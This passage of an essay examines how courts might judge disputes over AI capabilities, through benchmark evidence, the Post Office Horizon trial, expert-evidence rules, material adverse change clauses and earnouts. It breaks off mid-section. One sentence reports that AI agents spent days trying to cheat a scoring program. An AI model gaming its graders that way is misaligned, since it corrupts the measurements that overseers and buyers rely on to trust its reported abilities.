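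Error rate is the factor that would be hardest for a benchmark to meet. A statistician can calculate the error due to luck, as in the example of 112 successes out of 200. Errors in the answer key take more work to find. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained mistakes. Among the virology questions they checked, 57% did. But the court most needs to know how often a model that passes the benchmark cannot do the job. A laboratory can measure a breathalyzer's error rate by checking it against blood samples. For most benchmarks nobody has counted the failures, so an honest expert asked about them in cross-examination will usually have to say that she doesn't know how common they are.

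The lack of peer review for new scores is a smaller problem. Conference reviewers have examined many benchmarks, but a new model's score usually appears first in the developer's announcement, and the developer may have replaced the model before any journal could review the result. The Supreme Court said in Daubert that publication isn't essential, and reviewers seldom rerun the tests anyway.

Researchers generally accept the well-known benchmarks as a way to rank models, but far fewer accept that a given score means a model can do a given job. General acceptance also takes time, and by the time everybody trusts a benchmark, the best models may all score near the top of it.

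A judge should probably admit the 85% figure and could reasonably exclude the sentence about junior programmers. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The customer's expert in the Zero Energy dispute should face the same scrutiny. If he has never seen a model attack a network that people were defending, his opinion that the defenders would change the result is plausible, but he has no more data than the insurer's expert.

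### Deciding whom to believe

Judges have no formula for the second stage. They look at whether an expert got the facts right, conceded points that hurt the client, and reached a view that fits documents written before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. Clyde & Co's *Expert Evidence* (2026) describes an English case about twins in which the expert had mixed them up. The judge called her cross-examination "nothing short of a demolition". English judges have become more willing to criticize experts harshly, according to Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2026).

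These checks catch careless experts but are less useful when both experts are careful. A judge who can't follow the technical argument may then fall back on credentials and manner. A better sign is whether an expert can explain the other side's results. When two tests of the same model gave 56% and 44%, an expert who could show that the time limit caused most of the gap would deserve more weight than one who kept repeating 56%.

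### The Horizon trial

In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), an English High Court judge had to decide whether a large software system was reliable, with one expert on each side. About 550 subpostmasters, who run local post offices as self-employed contractors, had sued the Post Office over Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that their branches were short of money, the Post Office made subpostmasters pay, and it prosecuted many of them. The subpostmasters blamed the software for the shortfalls.

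According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the parties agreed that the court should resolve 15 issues about how Horizon operated and how reliable it was. One was how far bugs could have caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and another was whether Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls. Others concerned whether Fujitsu could change a branch's records remotely and whether the subpostmaster would know. None concerned whether a bug had caused a particular person's loss. This kept the trial to a manageable size but left the individual claims for later.

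Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, looked for faults in Horizon. He read incident reports called PEAKs and Fujitsu's Known Error Log, where support staff recorded problems and workarounds, and traced how particular bugs had affected branch accounts. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, studied Horizon's safeguards and estimated how often bugs could have affected a branch. Horizon had produced millions of monthly accounts, and he concluded that a bug was very unlikely to explain any given claimant's shortfall.

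Some invented figures show the danger in that reasoning. If bugs caused shortfalls in 5,000 of 3 million monthly accounts, the chance that they caused one in any given account is 1 in 600. But the claimants sued over months when money seemed to be missing, not over randomly chosen months. If theft and honest mistakes caused another 20,000 shortfalls, bugs caused 5,000 out of 25,000, or one in five. The judge objected to the assumptions behind Worden's figures and gave the calculation no weight. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by arguing that its agent deletes a customer's files only once in a million jobs, so this customer must have deleted them himself.

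Coyne's method depended on the logs, and the Post Office was slow to produce them. It at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log, and it produced roughly 200,000 PEAKs shortly before his first report was due. After the trial, it revealed that it had not disclosed thousands of earlier versions of log entries. According to the High Court's judgment, the Post Office had also applied during the trial for the judge to step down, but he refused.

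Mr Justice Fraser largely accepted Coyne's evidence. He found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust", that the version introduced in 2010 was slightly better, and that the version in use at the time of the trial was far more robust. He also found that there had been a material risk that bugs would cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". A few days before he gave judgment, the Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that parties need a realistic case supported by careful evidence from both experts and ordinary witnesses.

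A court could follow much of this procedure for an AI model, especially the agreed questions and the separate findings for each version. Coyne's method would be harder to copy. He could show what a bug had done to a branch because an ordinary bug has a cause that an engineer can find, but engineers can seldom trace an AI model's mistake to a line of code. The court would have to rely more on failure rates, the sort of evidence Worden offered, and would need someone to calculate them properly.

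### Presuming that the computer worked

More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown (2025). There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most after Horizon arrived in 1996. Parliament quashed the Horizon-era convictions by statute in May 2024.

England had a stricter rule about computer evidence until 2000. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had worked properly, or that any fault had not affected the record, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on technicalities and, in the Law Society Gazette's words, "got its way". Courts went back to presuming that a machine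 was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Law Commission, which recommended the change, made clear that this presumption covered computers, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020).

The presumption's part in the scandal is easy to overstate. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. But subpostmasters faced much the same problem in practice. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, could not prove that Horizon had caused a shortfall of about £26,000, and the High Court ordered him to pay it, along with £321,000 of the Post Office's costs.

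Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 in February 2026 but withdrew the amendment after a debate. In March she proposed admitting computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable, but she withdrew that too. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

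Those rules may not be enough. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because common law governs that. If the same is true of computer evidence, new rules could make prosecutors hand over error logs but could not abolish the presumption that computers work properly. Arbuthnot also asked for changes to the civil rules, which would matter more for AI capabilities because most disputes about them will be civil. A court should not presume that a program for scoring AI models worked properly, because METR found that agents have spent days trying to cheat one.

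### Appointing a neutral expert

Experts hired by the parties have a reason to favor their clients. Under Rule 706, a US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom the parties can question before the trial and cross-examine during it.

The best-known example comes from the 1990s lawsuits over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women blamed the implants for immune diseases. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists: the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell. About two years later, they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused such diseases. An Institute of Medicine committee reached the same conclusion in 1999. The women's lawyers objected that Tugwell had a conflict of interest because he had dealt with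 Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the defendants, while serving on the panel, but Pointer let him stay.

A panel that took two years to assess an AI model could decide only what an old version had been able to do. Asking a narrower question would help the panel finish sooner. Judge Robert Jones, who heard some of the implant cases in Oregon, used scientific advisers to help him decide whether the women's experts met the Daubert test, and he ruled before the end of 1996.

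Lawyers often object that a neutral expert becomes the real judge, and some evidence supports them. In a survey that Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only two of the 58 judges who answered the question said that their case had not come out as their appointed expert advised. If the neutral expert in an AI case has a mistaken view of elicitation, the judge may never notice.

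Defenders of neutral experts usually argue that a judge who agrees with one may do so because the expert is right, and that a judge without one still has to depend on somebody, usually a person one side is paying. Judges can also overrule a neutral expert, as the judge in Newman's case did when he rejected the special master's findings on the energy machine. But he later had the Bureau's measurements to support him. A judge with only a neutral expert's opinion has very little to check it against, so the expert should publish the raw results, and both sides' experts should be able to criticize them.

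### Making the experts talk to each other

A cheaper approach is to keep the parties' experts and have them give evidence together. The judge takes them through the issues one at a time, and they can question each other. Australian courts developed the practice, which lawyers call hot-tubbing, and English judges can order it too. Justice Steven Rares used it in a 2010 case about the APL Sydney, a container ship whose anchor had ruptured a gas pipeline near Melbourne.

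When Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, most of its members said it made experts easier to compare. But they were judging their own procedure, and nobody could tell whether their decisions had become more accurate. One risk is that the more confident speaker wins. In an AI case, that could well be the engineer who built the model, who can answer every objection with a detail that nobody else in the room can check.

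English courts also commonly tell experts to meet before the trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they don't and why. Coyne and Worden wrote four such statements and agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts. The Post Office's own expert had therefore accepted at least a dozen before the trial began.

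The same experts agreed that Horizon was "relatively robust", a phrase vague enough to suit either side, and the judge still found that the original version was not robust at all. A joint statement that an AI model is "generally reliable" would be just as useless. In the dispute over the 56% and 44% scores, a useful statement would list the attempts that both experts count as successes and give their agreed figure for the effect of the time limit.

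### Proposed Rule 707

Some of the evidence in these disputes will itself come from AI. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 to read transcripts. If an expert relies on such output in US federal court, Rule 702 applies. It is less clear what happens if a company presents a printout showing 246 passes out of 300 through an employee who knows nothing about the grading model.

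Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by requiring AI output to meet Rule 702's reliability standards even when no expert presents it. Most commenters on the first draft, which was open for public comment until February 2026, thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held the proposal back and revised it. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional cases, convincing validation tests could take the expert's place.

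Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether its records are enough to reproduce the output. These questions would suit a benchmark score better than Daubert's do, but the rule would not cover a score that an ordinary program or a person calculated.

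The federal rule is still a proposal. The committee that supervises the drafters also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafters planned an October symposium on whether they need the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on March 6, 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

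The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes extending it to what an AI told them, with exceptions that would still let courts admit some AI statements (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The federal drafters think hearsay is a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

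### Experts and chatbots

A chatbot's mistakes can also ruin a human expert's evidence. In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert in *LeDouxx v. Outliers* because his report cited academic articles that did not exist. The judge found that the false citations made his opinions unreliable under Rule 702 and had shattered his credibility. Without his testimony the plaintiff lacked enough evidence, so the judge dismissed the claims for good. The plaintiff's lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had produced the citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026). The experts had apparently not checked them.

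AI companies' own witnesses make this mistake too. In 2025, Anthropic and a group of music publishers disputed how large a sample of Claude's prompts and outputs the company should hand over. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that a defense expert's declaration cited an article with the wrong title and authors because someone had used an AI model to format the citation. The real article was linked elsewhere, so the error was less serious than inventing a source, but the judge still criticized it sharply.

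An expert's AI-assisted calculations are harder to check than a false citation. According to Charlotin's database of such cases, a damages expert in *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a trust, had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations and could not remember what he had asked it. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. An expert who uses a model to grade 300 transcripts should keep the prompts, the model's version and every output so that the other side can rerun the grading. England's Civil Justice Council has proposed that experts declare any AI tools they used for non-administrative work and what they used them for, according to Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*.

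## Deciding whether a change is large and lasting: material adverse change clauses

Even after a judge has decided which expert to believe, the contract may not specify how much the proven facts matter. Disputes over material adverse change clauses are almost entirely about that question. In a company sale, such a clause lets the buyer withdraw if the company declines badly enough between signing and payment, which can be months apart, often while regulators review the sale. For example, a company that agreed to buy an AI developer in the spring could find by autumn that a rival had overtaken the developer's best model.

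### The general test and its exceptions

*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018) reproduces a typical clause from the sale of the drug maker Akorn. The clause begins with a circular general test, under which a material adverse effect is any event that "has a material adverse effect" on the company's business, results or financial condition. Parties seldom try to define "material" more closely and instead bargain over the exceptions.

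Akorn's clause excluded wars, natural disasters, new laws, the effects of announcing the sale, and changes that affected the whole industry or economy. A fall in the share price or a missed forecast did not count by itself, but its cause could. But if an industry-wide change, a war or a disaster hurt Akorn disproportionately compared with others in its industry, the buyer could rely on the extra harm.

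The buyer therefore takes the risk of a general downturn, and the seller takes the risk of problems in its own business, which it understands better than the buyer does and is more able to prevent.

### Years rather than months

The usual test of how large and lasting a decline must be comes from *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (Strine, 2001). On January 1, 2001, Tyson, the leading US chicken distributor, agreed to buy IBP, the leading beef distributor, for $30 a share. After a severe winter, IBP's first-quarter operating earnings were 64% lower than a year earlier, and Tyson tried to back out. Strine ruled that the material adverse change clause protects a buyer only from "unknown events" that seriously damage the company's overall earning power for a significant time, which he expected a court to measure in years rather than months.

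Tyson's clause had no exception for industry conditions, so the winter could have counted if its effects had lasted. But IBP's earnings had always swung with the supply of cattle, and earnings began to recover after April. Strine still found the question close, because at its first-quarter pace IBP would have earned about $200 million a year, roughly half its five-year average of $386 million. Tyson, however, had offered no expert evidence of how much value IBP had lost, and Strine ordered it to complete the purchase.

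The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Hexion Speciality Chemicals, Inc., et al. v. Huntsman Corp* (2008) that a buyer invoking the clause faces a "heavy burden" and must prove the decline unless the contract clearly provides otherwise. Hexion had agreed in 2007 to buy Huntsman, another chemical company, for $10.6 billion including debt. A year later, Huntsman's forecast of its 2008 profit before interest, tax and depreciation was 32% lower than the one it had given bidders. The judge compared each period with the same period a year earlier. He refused to measure the decline from the original forecast because Hexion had accepted in the contract that Huntsman did not vouch for its forecasts. Year on year, profit had fallen 3% in 2007 and was forecast to fall another 7% in 2008, or 11% on Hexion's figures, which was far too small a decline to trigger the clause.

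Hexion's expert had also ranked Huntsman near the bottom of its industry on most measures. This didn't help Hexion, because a judge considers disproportionate harm only after finding a material effect. A buyer may still have to complete the deal if the company does much worse than its rivals in a mild downturn.

### Akorn's fall in earnings

Akorn made generic drugs, many of them injections and eye drops. On April 24, 2017, Fresenius agreed to buy it for $34 a share, or about $4.3 billion. That same day, Akorn reaffirmed its earnings forecast for the year. Its results then fell sharply from the same periods a year earlier, as shown below.

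| Period | Revenue | Operating income | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2017 | −29% | −84% | −96% |
| July to September 2017 | −29% | −89% | −105% |
| October to December 2017 | −34% | −292% | −300% |
| Full year 2017 | −25% | −105% | −113% |
| January to March 2018 | −27% | −134% | −170% |

A fall of more than 100% means a profit became a loss. Akorn had grown every year from 2012 to 2016, so it could not blame the fall on normal fluctuations in its business, as IBP had.

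Laster also found that the decline would last. New competitors had entered the markets for Akorn's three top products, and Akorn's chief executive admitted at trial that he had no reason to expect any of them to leave. Akorn had also lost an important contract. Outside analysts had cut their profit estimates for 2018, 2019 and 2020 by 63% to 67%, compared with 11% to 15% for similar companies. Daniel Fischel, the expert who presented most of this evidence for Fresenius, compared Akorn with a peer group that Akorn's own bank had chosen. Akorn's expert suggested no other peers and gave no opinion on whether the decline was disproportionate. He also would not agree that hopes of a sale were supporting Akorn's share price, which damaged his credibility.

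Akorn blamed "industry headwinds", such as pressure on drug prices and faster approval of competing drugs. Laster replied that new competitors for particular products were a problem for Akorn's own business, and that even if they were an industry problem, they had hurt Akorn disproportionately. Akorn argued in its *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2018) that competition is by definition an industry condition. It added that a single drug, ephedrine, had caused 15 percentage points of a 37% decline, and that without that drug it had done about as well as its peers. Excluding its worst product made Akorn's performance look better, and the appeal failed.

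Fresenius had to prove all this only to the ordinary civil standard. The "heavy burden" refers to how large and long a decline the buyer must prove. Some lawyers took the ruling to mean that Delaware had made it easier for buyers to withdraw, but *Chancery Court Reiterating High Bar for Proving MAE Requires Buyer to Honor Its Obligations* (2021) attributes the result to Akorn's extreme facts. Yet in a survey taken before the ruling and cited in Akorn's brief, about 90% of 32 respondents gave Akorn a better than even chance of winning.

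### The whistleblower letters

Fresenius, the buyer, had a separate ground for withdrawing. Akorn had promised in the contract that it complied with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. Fresenius could withdraw if that promise was so far from true that a material adverse effect was likely.

In October and November 2017, Fresenius received anonymous letters alleging that Akorn had broken those rules in developing and testing drugs. Fresenius used its contractual right of access to send in lawyers and technical consultants. Akorn did not fully investigate the allegations itself, because it did not want to find anything that might endanger the sale. Its lawyers mostly sat in on Fresenius's interviews.

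The consultants found serious problems with data at every site they visited. Laboratory staff could change or delete test results without leaving a trace. Akorn had known of these problems since 2016, when it hired a consultant who found seven critical faults at its plant in Decatur, Illinois. By March 2018 it had completed only 32% of the corrective work there. In 2012 a supervisor had apparently invented test data for an antibiotic, and in August 2017 Akorn's head of quality approved a submission to the FDA that still relied on invented data. Laster concluded that the head of quality knew the data were invented. A month after the trial, during an FDA inspection, somebody erased a database at another plant.

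The experts disagreed about how unusual all this was. Ron George, who led the buyer's consultants, had more than 40 years in the industry and had assessed four of Akorn's sites. He ranked Akorn's laboratories "with the worst" he had seen. Akorn's expert, Zena Kaufman, compared the types of fault at Akorn with those in published FDA letters to other companies and considered them fairly ordinary. But she had never carried out a data audit or visited an Akorn site, and her method could not show how serious or widespread each fault was. She conceded that Akorn had not been "fully transparent" with the FDA. Laster called George one of the most credible witnesses he had seen in court.

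Laster probably chose correctly, and the same reasoning applies to AI. An expert who counts types of failure in published reports on other models will know less about the disputed model than one who has tested it. Akorn did have a better-placed witness, who had led an audit that Akorn commissioned after the letters. He had spent months at its plants and testified that he saw the same problems throughout the industry. Akorn complained on appeal that Laster had ignored him.

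### Putting a price on bad data

Laster then had to estimate the damage. Akorn said repairs would cost $44 million and would not otherwise affect its value. The witness who read that figure out in court admitted she had "no idea" whether it was correct. Fresenius estimated $254 million in direct costs plus up to $1.9 billion in lost value, assuming Akorn would have to stop selling its products and redevelop the 24 most important ones.

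Laster treated these as the best and worst cases. He wrote that ideally he would have run computer simulations with varying assumptions. Without them, he settled on about $900 million, which he described as near the midpoint of the two sides' figures. The exact midpoint is about $1.1 billion if Fresenius's direct costs are included, so his figure leaned toward Akorn. He also had a report in which another of the buyer's experts calculated that a two-year delay to Akorn's products would reduce Akorn's value by $808 million.

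The $900 million loss was 21% of the $4.3 billion price. Neither side had given Laster evidence of what percentage a buyer would consider material, so he relied mainly on his own intuition and checked it against rough comparisons. A 20% fall in share prices is the common definition of a bear market. When a buyer claims a material adverse effect and the parties renegotiate, they cut the price by 15% on average. Sales paid for in shares often have terms that change the deal if the share price moves by about 10%. Fresenius had also signed despite knowing of two risks of about $100 million each, but the new loss was four to five times their combined size. Laster found the loss material but warned against treating 21%, or any other percentage, as a fixed threshold.

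Akorn objected that nothing in evidence supported the $900 million. This is a fair criticism of the precise figure but a much weaker one of the result, since by the buyer's calculation even a delay of a year and a half would have cost 16% of Akorn's value. The method is a greater danger, because if judges tend to settle near the middle, each side gains by submitting a more extreme estimate. In an AI case, the parties should give the judge a simulation with published assumptions, which would make such exaggeration harder.

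### Channel's false records

*Just Because a Really Bad Thing Happens Does Not Mean a Material Adverse Effect* (West, Slack and Glasser, 2019) describes Delaware's next ruling on such a clause, which went the other way. In 2017, Boston Scientific agreed to buy Channel Medsystems for up to $275 million, provided the FDA approved Channel's only product by September 30, 2019. The product, Cerene, was a medical device that uses cold.

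A month after signing, Channel discovered that its vice president of quality had falsified documents while stealing $2.6 million from the company. Some were in Cerene's application to the FDA. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Orders Acquiror To Consummate Merger* (2020), the judge found that Channel had been "transparent" about the fraud with both the FDA and its buyer, Boston Scientific. The FDA accepted Channel's plan to correct the problem in April 2018, according to Milbank's *Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific*. Boston Scientific terminated the agreement on May 11 anyway, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Scientific not allowed to cancel Channel Medsystems acquisition, court rules*.

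The FDA approved Cerene on March 28, 2019, six months before the deadline. In December the judge held that the fraud had made several of Channel's promises untrue, but that Boston Scientific had not proved a material adverse effect, according to Legal Newsline's *Boston Scientific must move forward with buying company*. He ordered it to complete the purchase.

Channel's evidence that its device worked was bad, but that did not mean the device failed to work. Akorn's buyer, Fresenius, however, got out of its deal without proving that Akorn's drugs were unsafe or ineffective. A drug company that cannot prove its drugs are safe may have to stop selling them, even if they are safe. The two companies differed mainly in how long it would take to replace the bad evidence. The FDA accepted Channel's plan for doing so within about four months of the discovery. Akorn could not show that its data were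 reliable at any of its main sites, and under Fresenius's plan the work would take at least four years.

Bad evidence about an AI model is usually much quicker to replace. Suppose a developer advertises a score of 85% on a benchmark, and the buyer learns that employees had trained the model on the answers. A tester with new tasks could measure the model again within days. If it scores 84%, the capability is there and the buyer has lost little, though it might reasonably doubt those employees' other results. If it scores 50%, the capability is missing and the judge has to decide how much it was worth. Akorn would be a closer comparison for a medical model whose approval relied on a falsified two-year hospital trial.

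### A rival release before closing

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $4 billion for an AI developer under a contract with Akorn's clause. A month later, a rival releases a model that makes the developer's product second-rate. For the next two quarters, the developer's revenue is 40% lower than a year earlier, while revenue at its typical peer is 25% lower. The buyer refuses to close.

A 40% fall is larger than any in Akorn's revenue, so its size should be easy to judge unless the developer had been growing fast. Suppose its quarterly revenue had doubled from $50 million to $100 million in the year before signing and then dropped to $60 million. Revenue would be 40% below its level at signing but 20% above the same quarter a year earlier, so it would count as growth under the Hexion method. That method removes seasonal swings, but these matter less to a young AI developer than to a chemical company,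 so a judge should be willing to depart from it here.

The parties would then argue about the exceptions. The buyer would say that a better competing product is an ordinary business risk, as it was for Akorn. The developer has a stronger reply than Akorn did, because the same release hurt nearly everyone in its industry. If the judge accepts that reply, the buyer can still claim disproportionate harm, but perhaps only for the part of the developer's fall that exceeds its peers'. Akorn's clause let a court count the "incremental" harm, and Akorn complained on appeal that Laster had not separated it from the rest. He didn't need to, because he had already found that the problems were specific to Akorn.

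The choice of peers also matters. If four peers each lost 25% of their revenue and the successful rival gained 50%, the five would show an average fall of only 10%. The table shows how much of the decline would count on each view, assuming for simplicity that the developer's value falls in proportion to its revenue.

| How the judge treats the rival's release | Decline that counts | Loss on a $4 billion price |
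|---|---|---|
| The developer's own business risk | 40% | $1.6 billion |
| Industry-wide, compared with the average including the rival | 30 points | $1.2 billion |
| Industry-wide, compared with the typical peer | 15 points | $600 million |

The buyer's case looks strong at $1.6 billion and doubtful at $600 million, although everyone accepts the same accounts. A carefully drafted contract would list the peer companies and state whether they include the one that caused the damage.

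The developer could also argue that the release was no surprise, since everybody in AI expects rivals to bring out better models. Strine's test refers to "unknown events", and Akorn compared its buyer to someone who knowingly buys a business in a flood zone and then complains about the water. Laster rejected this argument because the contract allocated risks through its exceptions and did not exclude events that the buyer could have foreseen. But another Delaware judge gave weight to the word "unknown" in a dispute over a license to sell Mrs. Fields cookies. Mondaq reports that he applied Strine's test even though nobody was buying a company, and that he counted it against the licensee that it had known about the problem when it signed. The license did not define a material adverse change, so a company licensing an AI model should define one and say whether foreseeable releases count.

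### Forecasting whether the developer will catch up

The buyer also has to prove that the harm will last, and the accounts aren't enough to prove that. The developer says that it will release a model as good as the rival's in five months and win its customers back. The buyer says that the best engineers are leaving and that the customers have signed three-year contracts with the rival. A judge can check the contracts and the resignations, but judging whether the next model will be good enough requires a forecast of AI progress at both companies, because the rival will be improving its model too.

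Judges have weighed competing business forecasts before. Hexion expected Huntsman to earn $809 million in 2009, while Huntsman expected $1.12 billion. The judge thought the answer lay somewhere in between, and outside analysts' average estimate of $924 million supported that view. Looking between the two sides' forecasts works when the truth probably lies there, but it is less safe in AI, where informed forecasts have sometimes all been wrong in the same direction.

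Even a reliable forecast can leave the legal answer unclear. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer will catch up and be worth 5% less than the agreed price, and a 40% chance that it will not and be worth 60% less. The most likely loss is trivial, but the average loss, weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60%, or 27%, which is more than the 21% that was material for Akorn. Akorn's clause covered effects that "would reasonably be expected", and Laster wrote that a mere risk of a material adverse effect is not enough. On that reading the buyer would probably lose the case, even though the company is now worth far less than the agreed price.

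Events during a case may show whether a change is large and lasting before the judge rules. Akorn's clause required the harm to be "continuing" at closing, and Laster considered FDA letters that arrived after the trial. If an AI case took about five months, as Akorn's did, the developer's next model might come out before the ruling. The judge could then look at test results and sales instead of predictions.

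### Writing a shorter period

Courts are fairly good at valuing a loss that has already appeared in a company's accounts, and Laster did a defensible job of valuing one that had not. But the requirement that harm last for years fits AI poorly. A six-month lead may be most of what the buyer is paying for, particularly if it plans to launch a product using the model this year. Under the usual test, losing that lead could count as a "short-term hiccup", even if it causes the buyer's launch to fail.

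A judge has some room to adjust the time frame. Strine asked what would matter over a "commercially reasonable period", and the Hexion judge assumed a long-term strategy only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". In 2007 a Tennessee court accepted that two bad quarters could be material in a sale that depended on heavy borrowing. A buyer that wants a model for a particular launch should therefore record that purpose in the contract. Otherwise the court will probably treat it as a long-term buyer.

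The parties can also replace the general test by agreeing that harm lasting six months is enough, or by using a specific trigger such as a score or a revenue figure, with the precautions that any capability condition needs. The Delaware Court of Chancery told Hexion that it could have bargained for protection against missed forecasts. Small changes in wording can have large effects. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, describes a Delaware ruling on a contract with an instruction to ignore words such as "material" in the seller's promises. The court also applied that instruction to the definition of "material adverse effect", which removed "material" from the test.

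Sellers have good reason to resist a short period. Suppose a developer has a one-in-five chance each quarter of falling far enough behind to meet the trigger, and the sale takes three quarters to close. The chance that the buyer can walk away is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The buyer would have something close to an option to purchase the developer, and the seller should charge for it through a higher price or a fee the buyer pays if it walks away. If several companies are bidding, as they were for IBP and Huntsman, the winner may have to accept the ordinary clause.

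## Deciding whether a milestone was reached, or would have been: earnouts

A material adverse change clause protects a buyer before it pays, and an earnout protects it afterward by holding back part of the price until the business or product reaches agreed milestones. Suppose the founders of an AI start-up are sure that their next model will beat its rivals, and the buyer doubts it. The buyer can pay $500 million now and promise another $300 million if the model passes an agreed test within two years. Both sides can accept these terms without arguing about the price, because each expects to be proved right.

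For those two years, though, the buyer runs the company. It decides how many engineers and how much computing power the model gets, and it saves $300 million if the model falls short. The founders will then blame the buyer, the buyer will blame the model, and a judge will have to settle the disagreement about the technology that the parties put off when they signed. (An outside investor's milestone, such as Amazon's for OpenAI, causes less of this trouble because the investor doesn't run the company.)

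If the model passed the test, the founders don't need to prove anything else, and a tester or accountant can often settle whether it passed without a court. If the model failed, the founders usually have to prove both that the buyer didn't try as hard as it had promised and that the model would have passed if the buyer had. They have to prove both because the model may have failed despite the buyer's efforts, or may have been going to fail even if the buyer had kept its promise.

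### Johnson & Johnson buys a robot

Auris Health was a start-up led by Frederic Moll, who had founded the company behind da Vinci, the leading surgical robot. Auris had two robots. Monarch steered a flexible tube through the lungs to find and sample tumors. iPlatform, still a prototype, was meant for abdominal surgery and had six arms mounted beneath the operating table. In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris for $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion more for meeting ten milestones, eight for FDA clearances and two for sales. The trial judge, Will (2024), reconstructed what happened next from the testimony of 32 witnesses and more than 6,000 exhibits in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*.

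J&J was developing a rival robot, Verb, which was about two years behind schedule. Auris feared that J&J would sacrifice iPlatform to rescue Verb, so it bargained for protection. J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones. The contract defined those efforts as J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, expected profit and the difficulty of getting approval. It could not act to avoid the earnout or consider the earnout's cost in its decisions.

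Four days after the sale closed, a J&J executive drafted a plan to compare the two robots. The plan became Project Manhattan, in which eight surgeons would test the robots on seven operations. Most of the surgeons knew Verb and had never used iPlatform. iPlatform's first full prototype was a few months old, while Verb had been through years of revisions. Auris reassigned more than 80 people to the contest and patched the software with what the head of the iPlatform project called "Band-Aids, duct tape, and baling wire".

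Both robots completed all seven operations, and J&J preferred iPlatform. But J&J then added parts of Verb to iPlatform and more than 200 Verb employees to the team, although its own documents predicted a delay of a year or more. When Alex Gorsky, the chief executive, asked why the combined robot looked less valuable than the two separate ones, a senior colleague replied that the figures improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", meaning the earnout, and Gorsky approved the plan.

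Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's clinical team had left. In April 2020 J&J wrote most of the milestones down to zero in its accounts, which produced a paper profit of $983.6 million. Fortis, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued that October, and J&J shelved iPlatform at the end of 2021.

### Did J&J try hard enough?

Will held that Project Manhattan broke the efforts promise by itself, because J&J would not have made a priority device compete with a rival to survive. She compared iPlatform with Velys, an orthopedic robot and the only similar priority device that J&J could identify. J&J had sought clearance for a simple version of Velys, paid the Velys team bonuses for speed and never merged the device with anything. For iPlatform, J&J insisted on starting with gastric bypass, a complicated operation that would sell more of its instruments, although simpler operations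 would have satisfied the first milestone.

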